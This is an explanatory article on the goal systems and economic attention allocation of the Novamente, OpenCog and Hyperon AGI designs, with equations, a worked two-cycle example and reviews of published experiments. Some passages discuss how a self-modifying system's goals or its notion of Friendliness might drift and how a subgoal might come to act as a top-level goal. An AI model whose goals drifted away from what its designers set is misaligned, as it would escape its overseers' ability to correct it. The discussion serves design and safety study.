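# Goals and Attention in the Novamente and OpenCog AI Designs

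## What were Novamente and OpenCog, and why did their goal systems matter?

Novamente and OpenCog are designs for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can handle many kinds of problems, including ones its builders never prepared it for. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician by training, has led both. Novamente dates from about 2001. In 2008 its developers released much of the code as an open-source project, OpenCog, and since about 2020 they have been rebuilding OpenCog almost from scratch under the name Hyperon. In each version, one large network holds the system's knowledge, and several learning and reasoning methods work on it side by side. The designers supply a few goals, which compete for memory and processing time through an internal economy.

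Those goals matter for safety because the designers wanted a system that could eventually rewrite its own programs and knowledge, and such a system might also change its goals.

### From Webmind to Hyperon

*OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) traces the project back to Goertzel's definition of general intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, which he gave in a book he dates to 1991. Goals were therefore part of the theory well before the software existed. His first large attempt at the software was Webmind, in the late 1990s. It was meant to run many pattern-recognising agents across the internet, but the computers and networks of the time were inadequate.

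Novamente kept most of Webmind's ideas but reorganized the program. Webmind's main loop went from agent to agent, and thinking was supposed to emerge from their combined activity. Novamente's main loop went from one mental process to the next (a round of logical inference, say, then a round of pattern mining), and each process acted on a common store of knowledge. Goertzel made the change because the new design better suited ordinary computers, which separate memory from processing. He built Novamente with Cassio Pennachin, Andre Senna, Pei Wang and others. The project produced a series of research papers and some limited practical uses, mainly in language processing and signal analysis.

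The 2008 release brought in outside contributors. One of them, Linas Vepstas, wrote a tool for finding patterns in the knowledge network, and the tool grew into its own programming framework. But OpenCog was hard to use and did not scale. When Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov connected it to Torch, a library for neural networks, OpenCog was much slower than Torch. That experience contributed to the decision to start again. By December 2021, according to *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (2021), part of the community was writing Hyperon, while the older code, renamed OpenCog Classic, stayed in practical use.

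### How much of it exists

The OpenCog code implemented only part of the design, which affects anything one can say about the system's goals. In January 2012, in the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), a published exchange with Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute, Goertzel called the OpenCog design "maybe 50% implemented". He said that even a finished version would start out as something like a childlike idiot savant in need of teaching. That October, Goertzel set out the full plan in *CogPrime* (2012), where he warned that the code contained only part of what the paper describes. CogPrime is the design for a mind, and OpenCog is the software framework in which his team was building it.

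Hyperon's infrastructure is further along than its cognitive architecture. The ASI Alliance, a group of decentralised-AI organisations that includes Goertzel's SingularityNET, announced Hyperon's Alpha 1 version at the Web Summit in Lisbon, with fast versions of the knowledge network and of a new programming language, MeTTa. In 2026, Goertzel wrote in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* that the infrastructure existed in "early but scalable form" and that he and his colleagues were still building a complete cognitive architecture on top of it.

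Goertzel gives more detail in a later post from the same year, *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*. The team's current OmegaClaw agents join large language models to knowledge graphs on Hyperon's network, and he calls them "not yet an AGI". The team plans to add one mechanism at a time from a design now named PRIMUS, measure whether it helps, and then keep, park or discard it. The list of component ideas includes economic attention, multiple objectives and learned subgoals. When Goertzel wrote the post, the team did not yet have the tests this plan depends on. Although the goal-related parts of the design have been on paper for years, he still treats their usefulness in a complete working system as an open question.

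### One network, many methods

The basic unit of the knowledge network is the atom, which is either a node or a link. A node might stand for Sam or for the idea of a frog, and a link might record that Sam is a frog. Goertzel and colleagues give a toy example in which the network holds three statements: Sam is a frog, Tom is a cat, and Sophia is a robot. The query "___ is a robot" matches the third statement and fills the blank with Sophia. Much of what Hyperon does is matching of this kind, on a far larger scale.

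The network differs from an ordinary database of facts in two ways. First, a link can join any number of nodes and can also point to another link. To store "Tom believes that Sam is a frog", the system can keep one link for the claim about Sam and a second that connects Tom to the first. The developers call this structure a metagraph. Second, programs written in MeTTa are part of the network, and running one rewrites other parts.

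Goals are also atoms, so the reasoning methods that work on facts can work on goals without translation. The format itself doesn't distinguish goals from knowledge or skills, so any special protection for a goal has to come from elsewhere in the design.

Goertzel argues in *CogPrime* for combining several methods, because nobody has found a single algorithm that produces general intelligence and because different kinds of memory suit different techniques. The design uses a probabilistic form of logic for facts, an evolutionary search for programs that carry out skills, and an internal simulation for remembered or imagined episodes. He expects the gain to come from these methods helping one another, which he calls "cognitive synergy". If logical inference stalls on how to open a certain drawer, the program search might find a sequence of movements that works, and the result goes back into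 the network as atoms that the logic can use. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes the algorithms as "referencing and updating the Atomspace and assisting each other as needed", where Atomspace is the project's name for the network.

With this kind of cooperation, the system has to choose what to process and what to forget, because the network may hold a vast number of atoms, every method could be applied to most of them, and the computer is finite. In these designs, the system does this through the attention economy, a scheme that gives atoms an internal currency. Goals help direct the flow of that currency.

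### Goals, subgoals and utility functions

In this literature, a goal is a representation of a state of the world that a system acts to bring about. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) gives the example of a person driving to work. She opens the car door to get into the car, gets in to drive to work, drives to work to do her job, and does her job to make money. Each step is a subgoal because she wants it only as a way to reach the next. If she wanted money for its own sake, which people seldom do, making money would be her top-level goal, which Yudkowsky calls a "supergoal".

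If she loses her keys, driving to work stops being useful and she takes the train instead, but her goal is still to make money. A system's subgoals change with the facts, or with its beliefs about them, but a top-level goal does not depend on them in that way.

A utility function is stricter than a list of goals. It assigns a number to every possible outcome, and the best action is the one with the highest expected number. Suppose a traveler values arriving on time at 10 and arriving late at 4. The car gets her there on time seven days in ten, so its expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. The train is on time nine days in ten, so its expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, and she should take the train. Now suppose that she also values breakfast with her children, and that the train leaves before breakfast. She can't choose using only a list of her two goals, but she can with a utility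 function, because it assigns a number to each combination, including "on time, no breakfast" and "late, with breakfast". A system with several top-level goals and no utility function needs another way to trade them off.

### Yudkowsky's hierarchy

The Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published Eliezer Yudkowsky's book-length proposal for Friendly AI in June 2001. He used the term for AI that benefits people and does not harm them, from the time it can make plans in the real world and for as long as it keeps improving. He thought it could improve very quickly and go far beyond the human level. He therefore made it a design rule that no safeguard may depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, and he thought it prudent to assume that nobody would be able to restrain it by force. Under these assumptions, safety depends mostly on the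 AI's own goals.

Yudkowsky proposed a hierarchy of goals with Friendliness at the top. Every other goal, including the AI's improvement of itself, has value only to the extent that the AI predicts it will serve Friendliness. He called the underlying mechanism a causal goal system. In his illustration, doing A has a desirability of 23.75 and not doing A has 8.94, so the net value of A is the difference, 14.81. If some event E has an 83% chance of leading to A, then E becomes a subgoal worth 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If one of the goals that A serves becomes less valuable, so that A's desirability drops to 19, A's net value falls to 10.06. E's value then falls to 8.35, because E has no value apart from its chance of leading to A.

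Subgoals in this scheme are a shortcut. Yudkowsky argued that a system with enough computing power could do without them and score every possible action directly by how well it is expected to fulfil the top-level goals. The hierarchy is therefore close to a utility function, with subgoals as stored intermediate results.

This design is appealing for safety because it makes many mistakes correctable. Yudkowsky's example is a mind that wants a wet sponge and believes that fire makes sponges wet. It will set the sponge alight, but once it learns better it will use water, without anyone changing its goals. A mistake in the top-level goal can't be corrected this way, because by definition that goal doesn't get its value from any prediction that could turn out false. Yudkowsky recognized this problem and did not want the top-level goal to be a fixed rule. He wrote that an ideal Friendly AI would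 act well even if all its programmers had misunderstood Friendliness. Much of the book is about how to get partway to that ideal.

Yudkowsky proposed the clean hierarchy for engineers and did not claim that people work this way. He wrote that "godawful mess" was the phrase that came to mind for human goals. One cannot point to a single level where a person's top-level goals are, he wrote, since they might be the person's stated philosophy, emotions, or pleasure and pain.

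### A sceptic's explicit goals

The book opens with an endorsement from Goertzel, then chief technology officer of Webmind, calling it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". Eleven years later he was much less sure that any mind could work as it proposed. In his March 2012 exchange with Muehlhauser, he suggested that it may be impossible to build a highly intelligent real-world system "strictly driven by explicit goals", and that such systems may naturally drift from some goals towards others. Yet the first key claim in the CogPrime paper of that October describes a system that spends much of its resources on achieving its goals, and the paper recommends writing those goals down as explicit statements. It also predicts that an AGI with a sensibly ethical goal system and rigorous reasoning about its goals should behave more ethically than any human being. By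 then Goertzel had also sketched GOLEM, a design for a self-modifying system meant to keep its initial goals, though he doubted that anyone could ever build it. His doubts and his designs may be compatible, since a system can spend much of its resources on explicit goals without being strictly driven by them, but that depends on what the goals in the designs do.

Nearly all the recorded doubts are Goertzel's own. The 2023 Hyperon paper has fourteen authors, but its case against treating goal achievement as the core of intelligence is a first-person quotation from a talk Goertzel gave that June. Goertzel and colleagues note in the paper that Hyperon is "not solely the product of one person" and that others may see its purpose differently. Potapov also explains at length, in his own voice, why the project needed a new programming language and its own kind of network, but these are engineering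 arguments that do not commit him to Goertzel's view of goals.

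## How does the attention economy share out processing and memory?

A reasoning method that combines statements two at a time has almost 500 billion possible pairs in a network of a million atoms. At a million pairs a second, one pass over them would take nearly six days. Most pairs yield no conclusion because the statements are unrelated, as with "Sam is a frog" and a statement about how to open a drawer. The pairs that do yield conclusions add new atoms, which makes the next pass longer.

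In a July 2008 mailing-list thread, *filing bugs & RFEs against OpenCog*, OpenCog developer Linas Vepstas called the project's description of attention allocation "utterly opaque to the non-initiate" and offered his own. He wrote that chains of probabilistic deduction multiply explosively, and that attention allocation cuts off the unpromising ones and keeps the system on topic. Joel Pitt, who was developing the method with Goertzel, accepted this summary and added that attention allocation also guides what the system forgets and whether it stores the rest in memory, on disk or on other machines.

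Goertzel has long treated the allocation of processing and memory as a central problem of AGI. In *Attention Allocation*, a chapter of their book on the OpenCog design, Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller (2014) call resource constraint the critical factor shaping real-world general intelligence. They cite Marcus Hutter's mathematical result that very simple programs can reach arbitrarily high intelligence with enormous computing resources, so the hard part is achieving high intelligence with limited ones. Helgi Pall Helgason similarly argued in a doctoral dissertation on attention in AGI that most AI architectures wrongly assume infinite or at least sufficient resources, although every real task has a time limit.

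*Patterns of Cognition* (2021) treats attention allocation as a series of decisions, each of which moves some importance from one atom to a connected atom. Dynamic programming, a standard technique for finding the best sequence of decisions, could in principle find the best series of transfers, but the paper calls the computation required "insanely expensive". OpenCog instead uses a crude approximation that takes little computation.

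### Two currencies and a bank

*Economic Attention Networks*, a paper by Ikle’, Pitt and colleagues for the 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, sets out that approximation in full. Every atom has two numbers. Its short-term importance (STI) represents how urgent the atom is now, and the system's processes use it to decide what to work on. Its long-term importance (LTI) represents how much the system would gain by keeping the atom in memory. An atom can be high in one and low in the other. The position of a ball rolling across the floor matters a great deal for two seconds and then hardly at all, while the meaning of "floor" is seldom urgent but worth keeping.

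STI and LTI behave like separate currencies. The program that holds the network and schedules the system's processes also acts as a central bank. When an atom is useful to a process such as logical inference, the process sends it a "stimulus", and the bank pays the atom wages in both currencies. Atoms also pay rent to the bank. The planning page *Economic Attention Allocation*, by the developer ferrouswheel, extends the scheme to the processes, which would earn wages for helping the system reach its goals and pay rent for the resources they use.

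The atoms with the highest STI make up the attentional focus, which serves as the system's working memory. An atom enters the focus when its STI rises above a threshold, called the focus boundary, and leaves when its STI falls below it. Atoms in the focus pass some of their currency to associated atoms along Hebbian links, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that connections strengthen between brain cells that are active together. The weight of a Hebbian link from A to B represents the probability that B is in the focus if A is, and the weight of an inverse link represents the probability that B is not.

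### The update equations

Each cycle begins with rent and wages. If $s_i$ is the STI of atom $i$, then

$$s_i \leftarrow s_i - \text{rent}_i + \text{wages}_i$$

For an atom with positive STI, the rent is

$$\text{rent}_i = \text{Rent} \times \max\left(0,\ \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{20\,s_i}{\text{recentMaxSTI}}\right)$$

"Rent" is a system-wide rate, recentMaxSTI is the highest STI that any atom has had recently, and the logarithm is natural. Atoms pay no rent if their STI is zero, negative, or less than a twentieth of recentMaxSTI. Above that level, doubling an atom's STI adds a fixed amount to its rent, so atoms with more STI pay more, but not in proportion to their STI.

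Ikle’ and colleagues wrote the wage equation for memory experiments, in which the experimenter stimulates a chosen pattern of atoms, the cue:

$$\text{wages}_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\text{Wage} \times \text{Stimulus}}{\sum_j p_j} & \text{if } p_i = 1 \\[2ex] \dfrac{\text{Wage} \times \text{Stimulus}}{n - \sum_j p_j} & \text{if } p_i = 0 \end{cases}$$

Here $n$ is the number of atoms, $p_i$ is 1 for atoms in the cue and 0 for all others, Stimulus is the amount the experimenter gives out, and Wage is the rate at which the bank converts stimulus into STI. Under the equation as printed, the atoms in the cue and the atoms outside it receive the same total, so each cue atom gets more than each of the others only if there are fewer cue atoms. In a network of 1,000 atoms with a cue of 10, each cue atom gets 99 times as much as each of the others.

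Ikle’ and colleagues say that both rent and wages rise with an atom's STI. The rent equation includes this relationship, but the wage equation has no STI term. Wages presumably rise with STI because processes pick high-STI atoms more often, which gives those atoms more chances to be useful and earn wages.

The next equations update the links. First, each atom's STI becomes a fraction, $\text{norm}_i = s_i / \text{recentMaxSTI}$ (for an atom with negative STI, the divisor is the recent minimum instead). The product of two atoms' fractions measures how far both are important at once, and it moves the weight $c_{ij}$ of the link between them:

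$$\text{conj} = \text{norm}_i \times \text{norm}_j \qquad c'_{ij} = \text{ConjDecay} \times \text{conj} + (1 - \text{conj})\,c_{ij}$$

ConjDecay is another system-wide setting. When two atoms repeatedly have high STI at the same time, the weight of their link moves towards ConjDecay, faster when their joint importance is higher. If the new weight is positive, it applies in both directions; if it is negative, it stands for an inverse link and applies in only one.

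Then importance spreads. The link weights go into a matrix $D$, whose entry $d_{ij}$ is the share that atom $j$ passes to atom $i$. A setting called MaxSpread limits the total share an atom can pass on, and the atom keeps the rest, so every column of $D$ adds up to 1. The spreading acts on STI rescaled to run from 0 for the poorest atom to 1 for the richest:

$$v_i = \frac{s_i - \text{minSTI}}{\text{maxSTI} - \text{minSTI}} \qquad v' = Dv$$

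The program then converts the new values $v'$ back to the original scale. Under the simplest rule, only atoms in the focus spread their importance. Ikle’ and colleagues also tried a softer rule, under which an atom spreads with probability

$$\frac{\tanh\big(\text{shape} \times (s_i - \text{FocusBoundary})\big) + 1}{2}$$

An atom exactly at the boundary then has an even chance of spreading, and "shape" sets how sharply the chance changes on either side.

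LTI follows analogous equations. At each update the system also forgets a fixed percentage of the links, the ones with the lowest LTI.

Rent and wages only move currency between the atoms and the bank, and spreading doesn't create any because the columns of $D$ add up to 1. The total therefore stays constant unless the controlling program deliberately inflates or deflates it. The atoms' share of the total can still drift, and the program can limit this in two ways. It can reset the rent rate to recent stimulus times Wage, divided by the number of atoms recently in the focus. It can also charge every atom an equal tax, which brings the atoms' funds back towards the middle of a target range.

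### Two cycles by hand

The figures in this example are invented. The network has three atoms: *drawer*, *handle* and *frog*. The system has been processing information about frogs and now has to open a drawer. The rent rate is 4, recentMaxSTI stays at 100 and the focus boundary is 40. With these settings, an atom's rent is 2 × log($s$/5). A link of weight 0.1 joins *drawer* and *handle*, and *frog* has no links. In each cycle, *drawer* proves useful and earns 12. For simplicity, the other two atoms earn nothing, and the links stay fixed until the end.

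| | Drawer | Handle | Frog | Bank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 38.0 | 10.0 | 46.0 | 106.0 | 200.0 |
| Cycle 1, after rent and wages | 45.9 | 8.6 | 41.6 | 103.9 | 200.0 |
| Cycle 1, after spreading | 42.2 | 12.3 | 41.6 | 103.9 | 200.0 |
| Cycle 2, after rent and wages | 49.9 | 10.5 | 37.4 | 102.2 | 200.0 |
| Cycle 2, after spreading | 46.0 | 14.4 | 37.4 | 102.2 | 200.0 |

In the first cycle, *drawer* pays 2 × log(7.6), or 4.1, and earns 12, so its balance rises from 38 to 45.9 and it enters the focus. *Handle* pays 1.4 and *frog* pays 4.4. The bank takes in 9.9 and pays out 12, so its reserve falls by 2.1. *Drawer* then spreads a tenth of the difference between its balance and that of *handle*, the poorest atom, which is 0.1 × (45.9 − 8.6), or 3.7. *Frog* is also in the focus but has no atom to spread to.

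In the second cycle the rents are 4.3, 1.8 and 4.2. *Frog* has earned nothing for two cycles and falls to 37.4, which takes it out of the focus. *Drawer* passes another 3.9 to *handle*.

*Handle* has earned no wages, but it ends with more than it started with because of the link, without which it would have fallen to 7.5. The system hasn't yet found a use for the handle, but handles have mattered along with drawers before, so spreading makes the reasoning methods more likely to try it.

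The link equation can connect atoms that are important at the same time even if they were not useful together. Suppose it is applied once at the end, with ConjDecay at 0.5. *Drawer* and *handle* have fractions of 0.46 and 0.144, whose product is 0.066, and their link rises from 0.1 to about 0.126. *Drawer* and *frog* have fractions of 0.46 and 0.374, and they gain a new link of about 0.086, although *frog* was left over from the previous topic. If these two were seldom important together again, later updates would barely change the new link's weight, because the product would be near zero. The system would have to remove the link by forgetting it, on the basis of low LTI.

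The bank also lost money in both cycles. With wages of 12 and one atom in the focus, the rent correction would raise the rent rate from 4 to 12.

### Why economics and not neurons?

Ikle' and colleagues considered calling their method "Economic Neural Networks", because importance spreads along links much as activation spreads in a neural network. They decided against the name because they did not intend to model the brain. They wanted equations that would do certain jobs inside an AI system that does not imitate one.

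The attention economy has been compared to the Hopfield network, a classic neural model of memory. The network's units switch each other on and off through weighted connections until they settle into a stable pattern. If the connections store the right patterns, the network can start from a damaged version of one and recover the original. A Hopfield network has a single kind of activation with no fixed total, so any number of units can be active at once. This is a drawback for sharing out a computer's time, because a processor can't work on one thing without neglecting another. The attention economy roughly matches this limit by fixing the supply of short-term importance (STI), so an atom can gain STI only if other atoms or the bank lose it. A second currency, long-term importance (LTI), lets the system keep an atom in memory without also having to process it.

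On the other hand, Hopfield networks come with better mathematical guarantees. By a standard theorem, a network will settle into a fixed pattern if the connection between any two units has the same weight in both directions. OpenCog's designers also wanted links that could be stronger one way than the other. Goertzel explained in a mailing-list message of August 2008 that the theorem does not apply to networks with such links. These networks can hold patterns that repeat in cycles or behave chaotically, he wrote, but people have seldom used them as practical memories because of the extra complexity.

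Ikle’ and colleagues give their own convergence theorem for the softer spreading rule with suitable values of "shape", but their proof does not fully support it. They put one atom's STI after rent and wages into the formula for the probability of spreading, and show that repeating this combined calculation leads to a fixed point. However, the formula gives a probability, not a new STI value, and the proof leaves out the exchange of currency between atoms.

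They also designed a second version of the equations to converge. It tracks the average gap between what each atom takes in and what it pays out. After collecting rent, the program redistributes some of it as "welfare" to atoms that are running a deficit, and after paying wages it taxes atoms that are running a surplus. Atoms spread importance one at a time, and the program chooses them so that the average gap stays about the same. With the right settings, the gap shrinks until no atom makes a profit or a loss. The designers sketched the argument for this but put off the full proof. They also noted that convergence might not be desirable. It suits a memory, which should settle on an answer, but a system's attention has to keep moving if it is to notice events such as a kettle boiling.

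The economic approach also needs a lot of tuning. The rent rate, the wage rate, the focus boundary, MaxSpread, ConjDecay and "shape" all affect the result, in ways that were still being worked out in 2009. Some later work on this problem drew on neural-network research. *Nonlinear-Dynamical Attention Allocation via Information Geometry* (2011) adapted the "natural gradient", a method for training neural networks that Shun-ichi Amari developed, and reported a dramatic improvement in attention allocation on small test cases.

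### The memory experiments

The 2009 experiments tested whether the attention economy could also serve as an associative memory, which recalls a whole pattern from a noisy or partial version of it. The researchers used the OpenCog implementation of the first set of equations. They first trained the network on a series of patterns, each a list of which atoms to stimulate and which to leave alone. Then they presented noisy versions as cues and checked whether the network settled into the original pattern. They tested both the ordinary link-learning equation and an alternative that Amos Storkey had devised to raise the capacity of Hopfield networks.

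Ikle' and colleagues defined capacity as the number of patterns the network could retrieve with high accuracy. They found it "generally comparable" to that of a Hopfield network with the same number of nodes and links, but only with settings that let a whole pattern fit into the attentional focus. Capacity increased with the number of links, as it does in a Hopfield network. They gave no network size, number of patterns, noise level or retrieval rate, and left those details for a later publication.

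The condition about the focus matters because patterns in a typical Hopfield experiment cover between a fifth and a half of the network, which would need an enormous focus. The authors expected OpenCog's patterns to cover a share of the network ten to a hundred times smaller. But in a network of a million atoms, even a hundredth of a fifth is 2,000 atoms, which is still a large working memory.

They called their partial remedy map formation. When the economy repeatedly settles into the same group of atoms, the system creates a new atom to represent the group. Their preliminary results suggested that this raised capacity beyond what the economy could manage alone. The system can also apply its logic to the new atom, where before it had only a recurring pattern of activity.

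### Attention as a guide for logical inference

The attention economy's main job is to guide the other methods. Logical inference is the natural test, since the explosion of possibilities is worst there. The 2009 paper describes the intended loop. The inference program picks one of many possible steps at random, favoring steps whose atoms have high STI. If the step makes the system more confident in what it knows, the atoms involved receive STI and LTI in proportion to the gain in confidence. The economy then runs a cycle, which raises the STI of associated atoms, and the inference program chooses its next step with the new odds. If a group of atoms is often useful together, finding a use for a few of them should raise the STI of the rest.

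Harrigan, Goertzel and colleagues (2014), in *Guiding Probabilistic Logical Inference with Nonlinear Dynamical Attention Allocation*, tried this on two standard problems that other researchers had used for Markov logic networks, a rival way of combining logic with probability. In the small "smokes" problem, the program uses facts about who smokes and who is friends with whom to estimate each person's probability of getting cancer. OpenCog's logic gave Edward a probability of 0.62, Anna 0.50, and Bob and Frank 0.45 each. The Markov logic network gave Edward 0.75, Anna 0.65, Bob 0.50 and Frank 0.45. The larger problem was to sort research papers into categories by their authors and citations. The full version had 51,000 entities and 430,000 pieces of evidence, and a reduced version had 1,000 pieces of evidence.

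OpenCog's logic handled the problems adequately, but attention helped little. Harrigan and colleagues called their results "more educational than successful" and explained that the problems contain hardly any irrelevant information. In the smokes problem, nearly every fact bears on the question, so a method for picking out relevant facts has little to filter out. The researchers predicted that attention would help if a good deal of irrelevant information were added.

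Two years later, Goertzel, Belachew and colleagues (2016) tested the prediction in *Controlling combinatorial explosion in inference via synergy with nonlinear-dynamical attention allocation*. They added varying numbers of random smokers, each with five random associates, to the smokes problem. The inference program took five steps per cycle and chose its starting atoms by STI. When it reached a surprising conclusion, the system raised that conclusion's STI. A conclusion counted as surprising if, for example, the probability that Bob smokes differed a lot from the probability for an average person in the network.

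Over 100 runs, the number of cycles the system needed to reach the right conclusions varied erratically, but above a low level of noise it stayed in about the same range as the noise increased. Without attention, the program failed to find the conclusions once there was any appreciable noise. In principle it would have found them eventually, but it spent its time on random possibilities.

This is the best evidence that the attention economy works as its designers intended, but it comes from one toy problem and a comparison with a program that had no guidance. A much simpler rule, such as "start from the most surprising facts", might have done as well, and the experiment can't separate the economy's contribution from the surprise measure's. The researchers also had to fix two problems in the economy. The focus had no size limit and sometimes grew so large that it filled with noise and slowed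 inference, so they capped it at 30 atoms. The original rule left rent and wages out of balance until the bank's reserve was far from its starting value. This made the system erratic, so they adjusted rent in every cycle.

The cap is hard to reconcile with the 2009 memory results. If the network can store only patterns that fit into its focus, a focus of 30 atoms limits each pattern to 30 atoms. That may be enough for a system that forms new atoms to represent groups, much as people remember a phone number in chunks, but the 2016 experiment did not test memory.

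### Does it run in Hyperon?

Hyperon's version of the attention economy is a separate package. In 2023 the Hyperon team still had to move the economy into the new system, although Goertzel and colleagues already described Hyperon's working memory as the set of atoms whose short-term importance (STI) is above the focus boundary. The software company iCog Labs has since rewritten the economy in MeTTa, Hyperon's programming language, as a package called *metta-attention*. In March 2025 the package's instructions listed version 0.2.1 of MeTTa as a requirement. By June 2026 they listed PeTTa, a version of the language that runs on the logic-programming system SWI-Prolog. The package includes tests of individual parts and an experiment that uses data from WordNet and ConceptNet, two large public collections of word meanings and everyday facts. The instructions explain how to run the experiment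 but give no results.

Long-term importance (LTI) is less obviously needed in Hyperon than it was in 2009, when the problem was what to keep in one computer's memory. Andre Senna, who led the design of Hyperon's distributed network, tested a prototype with 300 million atoms on five servers. He wanted to keep the most relevant atoms in local memory and the rest on disk or on other machines. Ordinary databases predict what a program will need next from what it has used recently or what is stored nearby, but Senna found that this works badly for this kind of network. His solution was to let programs specify patterns, and to move atoms in and out of local memory when they match. A system could combine these patterns with LTI, but the patterns can also serve part of LTI's purpose without any currency.

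The classic OpenCog system no longer uses the attention economy. According to the project's current list of its components, "proxy nodes", which route data between parts of the network, replace the attention bank.

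## How do top-level goals steer attention and action?

In the memory and inference experiments, atoms gained importance because an experimenter stimulated them or because the system had reached a surprising conclusion. In the complete designs, atoms also gain importance from the top-level goals. These goals receive activation or currency, and the system passes some of it to the subgoals and procedures that it predicts will help achieve them.

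### A goal node for Friendliness

Goertzel described an early version of this idea in March 2002, when he posted a rough draft from an unfinished book on Novamente to a mailing list. Yudkowsky had asked him to write about Novamente's goal system. According to *Novamente goal system* (2002), one of the system's goals was a node named MaximizeFriendliness, which was very close to Yudkowsky's concept of Friendliness.

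Unlike Yudkowsky's proposal, Novamente had no built-in hierarchy, so its other goals did not automatically depend on MaximizeFriendliness. Goertzel thought that the right settings could produce the same basic effect. The designers would have to do two things:

- constantly feed activation to the MaximizeFriendliness node
- encourage the system to form links which record that another goal inherits from MaximizeFriendliness, so that it treats the other goal as a subgoal

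The extra activation would make the system pursue Friendliness eagerly, and the links would form something like Yudkowsky's hierarchy. For example, a system with the goal of answering questions accurately might conclude that accurate answers benefit people. It could then link this goal to MaximizeFriendliness and pursue accuracy as a way of being friendly.

The result is only an approximation, because Novamente could still pursue a goal with no link to Friendliness if that goal's node had enough activation. Friendliness would come first only while the settings kept its activation higher than that of the other goals. Encouraging links to Friendliness might also lead the system to form connections that the evidence doesn't support, and then to pursue a harmful goal as though it were a friendly one. Goertzel worried instead that the system's notion of Friendliness might drift as the system modified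 itself.

### Requests for service

OpenCog's goals have currency instead of activation. *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 2* (Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller, 2013), the volume that covers the design in detail, sets out the rules for spending this currency.

Each system starts with a fixed set of top-level goals. The book's examples include staying alert and alive, learning new things, getting reward from teachers and enjoying rich social interactions. A more advanced system might also have ethical goals, such as promoting joy, growth and choice. The central bank gives each top-level goal some short-term importance (STI) to spend, and the amounts set the goals' relative priorities. The goals also get long-term importance (LTI) so that the system doesn't delete them by accident, which Goertzel and colleagues write would be "in a sense a sort of suicide".

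A goal atom describes a state of affairs, and it is true to the extent that this state holds. If achieving B makes it likely that goal A will also come about, the system can treat B as a subgoal of A. It then issues a "request for service" from A to B, which is a promise of payment. The system can pay B when B needs the currency, or withdraw the promise on A's behalf at any time before then. It can issue promises from B to B's own subgoals in the same way.

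Promises let the system offer the same currency to any number of subgoals at once without increasing the total amount. Suppose a robot's energy goal has 60 units, and the robot can either find an electrical outlet or get a new battery. The system can promise 60 units to each subgoal. If the outlet subgoal redeems its promise first, it gets the 60 units and the system cancels the other promise.

Some goals require several things to happen together. The book's example is a game of fetch, in which the player has to get the ball and then deliver it. If the goal of playing fetch has 10 units, the two subgoals receive a joint promise with the constraint

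$$\text{get ball} + \text{deliver ball} \leq 10$$

Neither subgoal can redeem its share alone, because the system must first find a split that fits the limit, such as 6 units for getting the ball and 4 for delivering it. If a subgoal succeeds without using all its funds, the goal above it stops offering more until the subgoal is needed again.

Goertzel and colleagues define an atom's "promise" as the total value of the requests for service it holds. Only top-level goals can start a chain of requests, so an atom's promise shows how much those goals currently depend on it. They also use promise to measure the extent to which an atom is a goal, so an atom can become more or less of a goal over time.

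This gives the system flexibility, but the funding can also go wrong. A subgoal that serves several top-level goals might collect more currency than any one of them and start to act as a top-level goal itself. The system might also forget why it adopted a subgoal. For example, a robot might go to the kitchen to please Bob because Bob usually works there. If Bob moves to the study but the old link remains, the kitchen subgoal will keep drawing currency even though it no longer pleases him. The book calls this kind of outcome "obviously very bad" and suggests tuning the system to check its reasons for subgoals often. The opposite problem is that a system with both easy and hard top-level goals may stop pursuing the hard ones.

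Yudkowsky's hierarchy is in principle less prone to the kitchen problem because it recalculates each subgoal's value from the goals above it, but in practice any system that stores those values has to keep them up to date.

### How the system chooses an action

Promises determine how much a goal can spend, but the system also needs to know what to spend it on. It uses rules of the form

$$\text{context} \wedge \text{procedure} \rightarrow \text{goal}$$

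A rule of this kind means that if the context holds and the system carries out the procedure, it has some probability of achieving the goal. In one of the book's examples, the context is that Bob has told the agent to do X, the procedure is doing X, and the goal is pleasing Bob. The estimated probability is 0.9, and the weight of the evidence for that estimate is also 0.9.

The system can estimate these numbers by checking what happened when Bob gave instructions in the past. It can also reason by analogy from people who resemble Bob, or use what Bob has said about himself. To learn from experience more generally, the system keeps tables of which atoms each process used in each cycle and how far the system achieved each goal. Other processes can then search the tables for patterns. This gives goals a second influence on attention, because atoms that helped with a goal in the past can gain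 importance now. According to the book, the method is highly accurate but takes a lot of computation.

A pattern in the tables may be misleading. Roosters often crow just before sunrise, so a naive system with the goal of making the sun rise might try to make a rooster crow. Goertzel and colleagues expect that one failed attempt would correct the belief that crowing causes sunrise, and that a system with enough background knowledge would discount it before acting on it.

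Once its rules are in place, the system selects a goal and then a procedure. It looks for a goal that is both very promising and feasible. It estimates feasibility as sets of three numbers: a degree of achievement, an amount of effort, and the likelihood of achieving the goal to that degree with that effort. Even without a plan for a goal, it can estimate feasibility from similar goals.

The system looks for the procedure that best balances the probability of achieving the chosen goal against the effort required. It places this procedure in a pool of active procedures, along with a promise of currency. Another program, the execution manager, selects which procedures in the pool to run together. For example, an agent building a tower to please Bob might be able to stack the blocks while watching Bob for signs of approval. As each part of a procedure runs, it redeems some of its promised currency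 to pay for processing. The procedure returns any leftover currency to the goal that funded it.

The book names the quantities that go into these choices but gives no formula for combining them. It also treats effort in two ways. The chapter on action selection weighs effort against probability, while the chapter on attention allocation recommends choosing the procedure with the strongest rule and writing any concern about effort into the goal itself. These approaches can lead to different choices. Suppose one way of cheering Bob up works 90% of the time and takes an hour, and another works 85% of the time and takes a minute. A system that weighs effort would probably choose the one-minute method, while one that follows the strongest rule would choose the one-hour method unless its goal was to cheer Bob up quickly or with little effort.

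Whichever approach it takes, the system needs fast predictions. Min Jiang, one of Goertzel's collaborators, proposed treating the choice as a game between the agent and the world. The agent has to predict how the world will respond to its action, what it could usefully do next, how the world would respond to that, and so on. Goertzel and colleagues considered this calculation far too difficult to do in real time unless the system could first reduce the world's responses to a few features.

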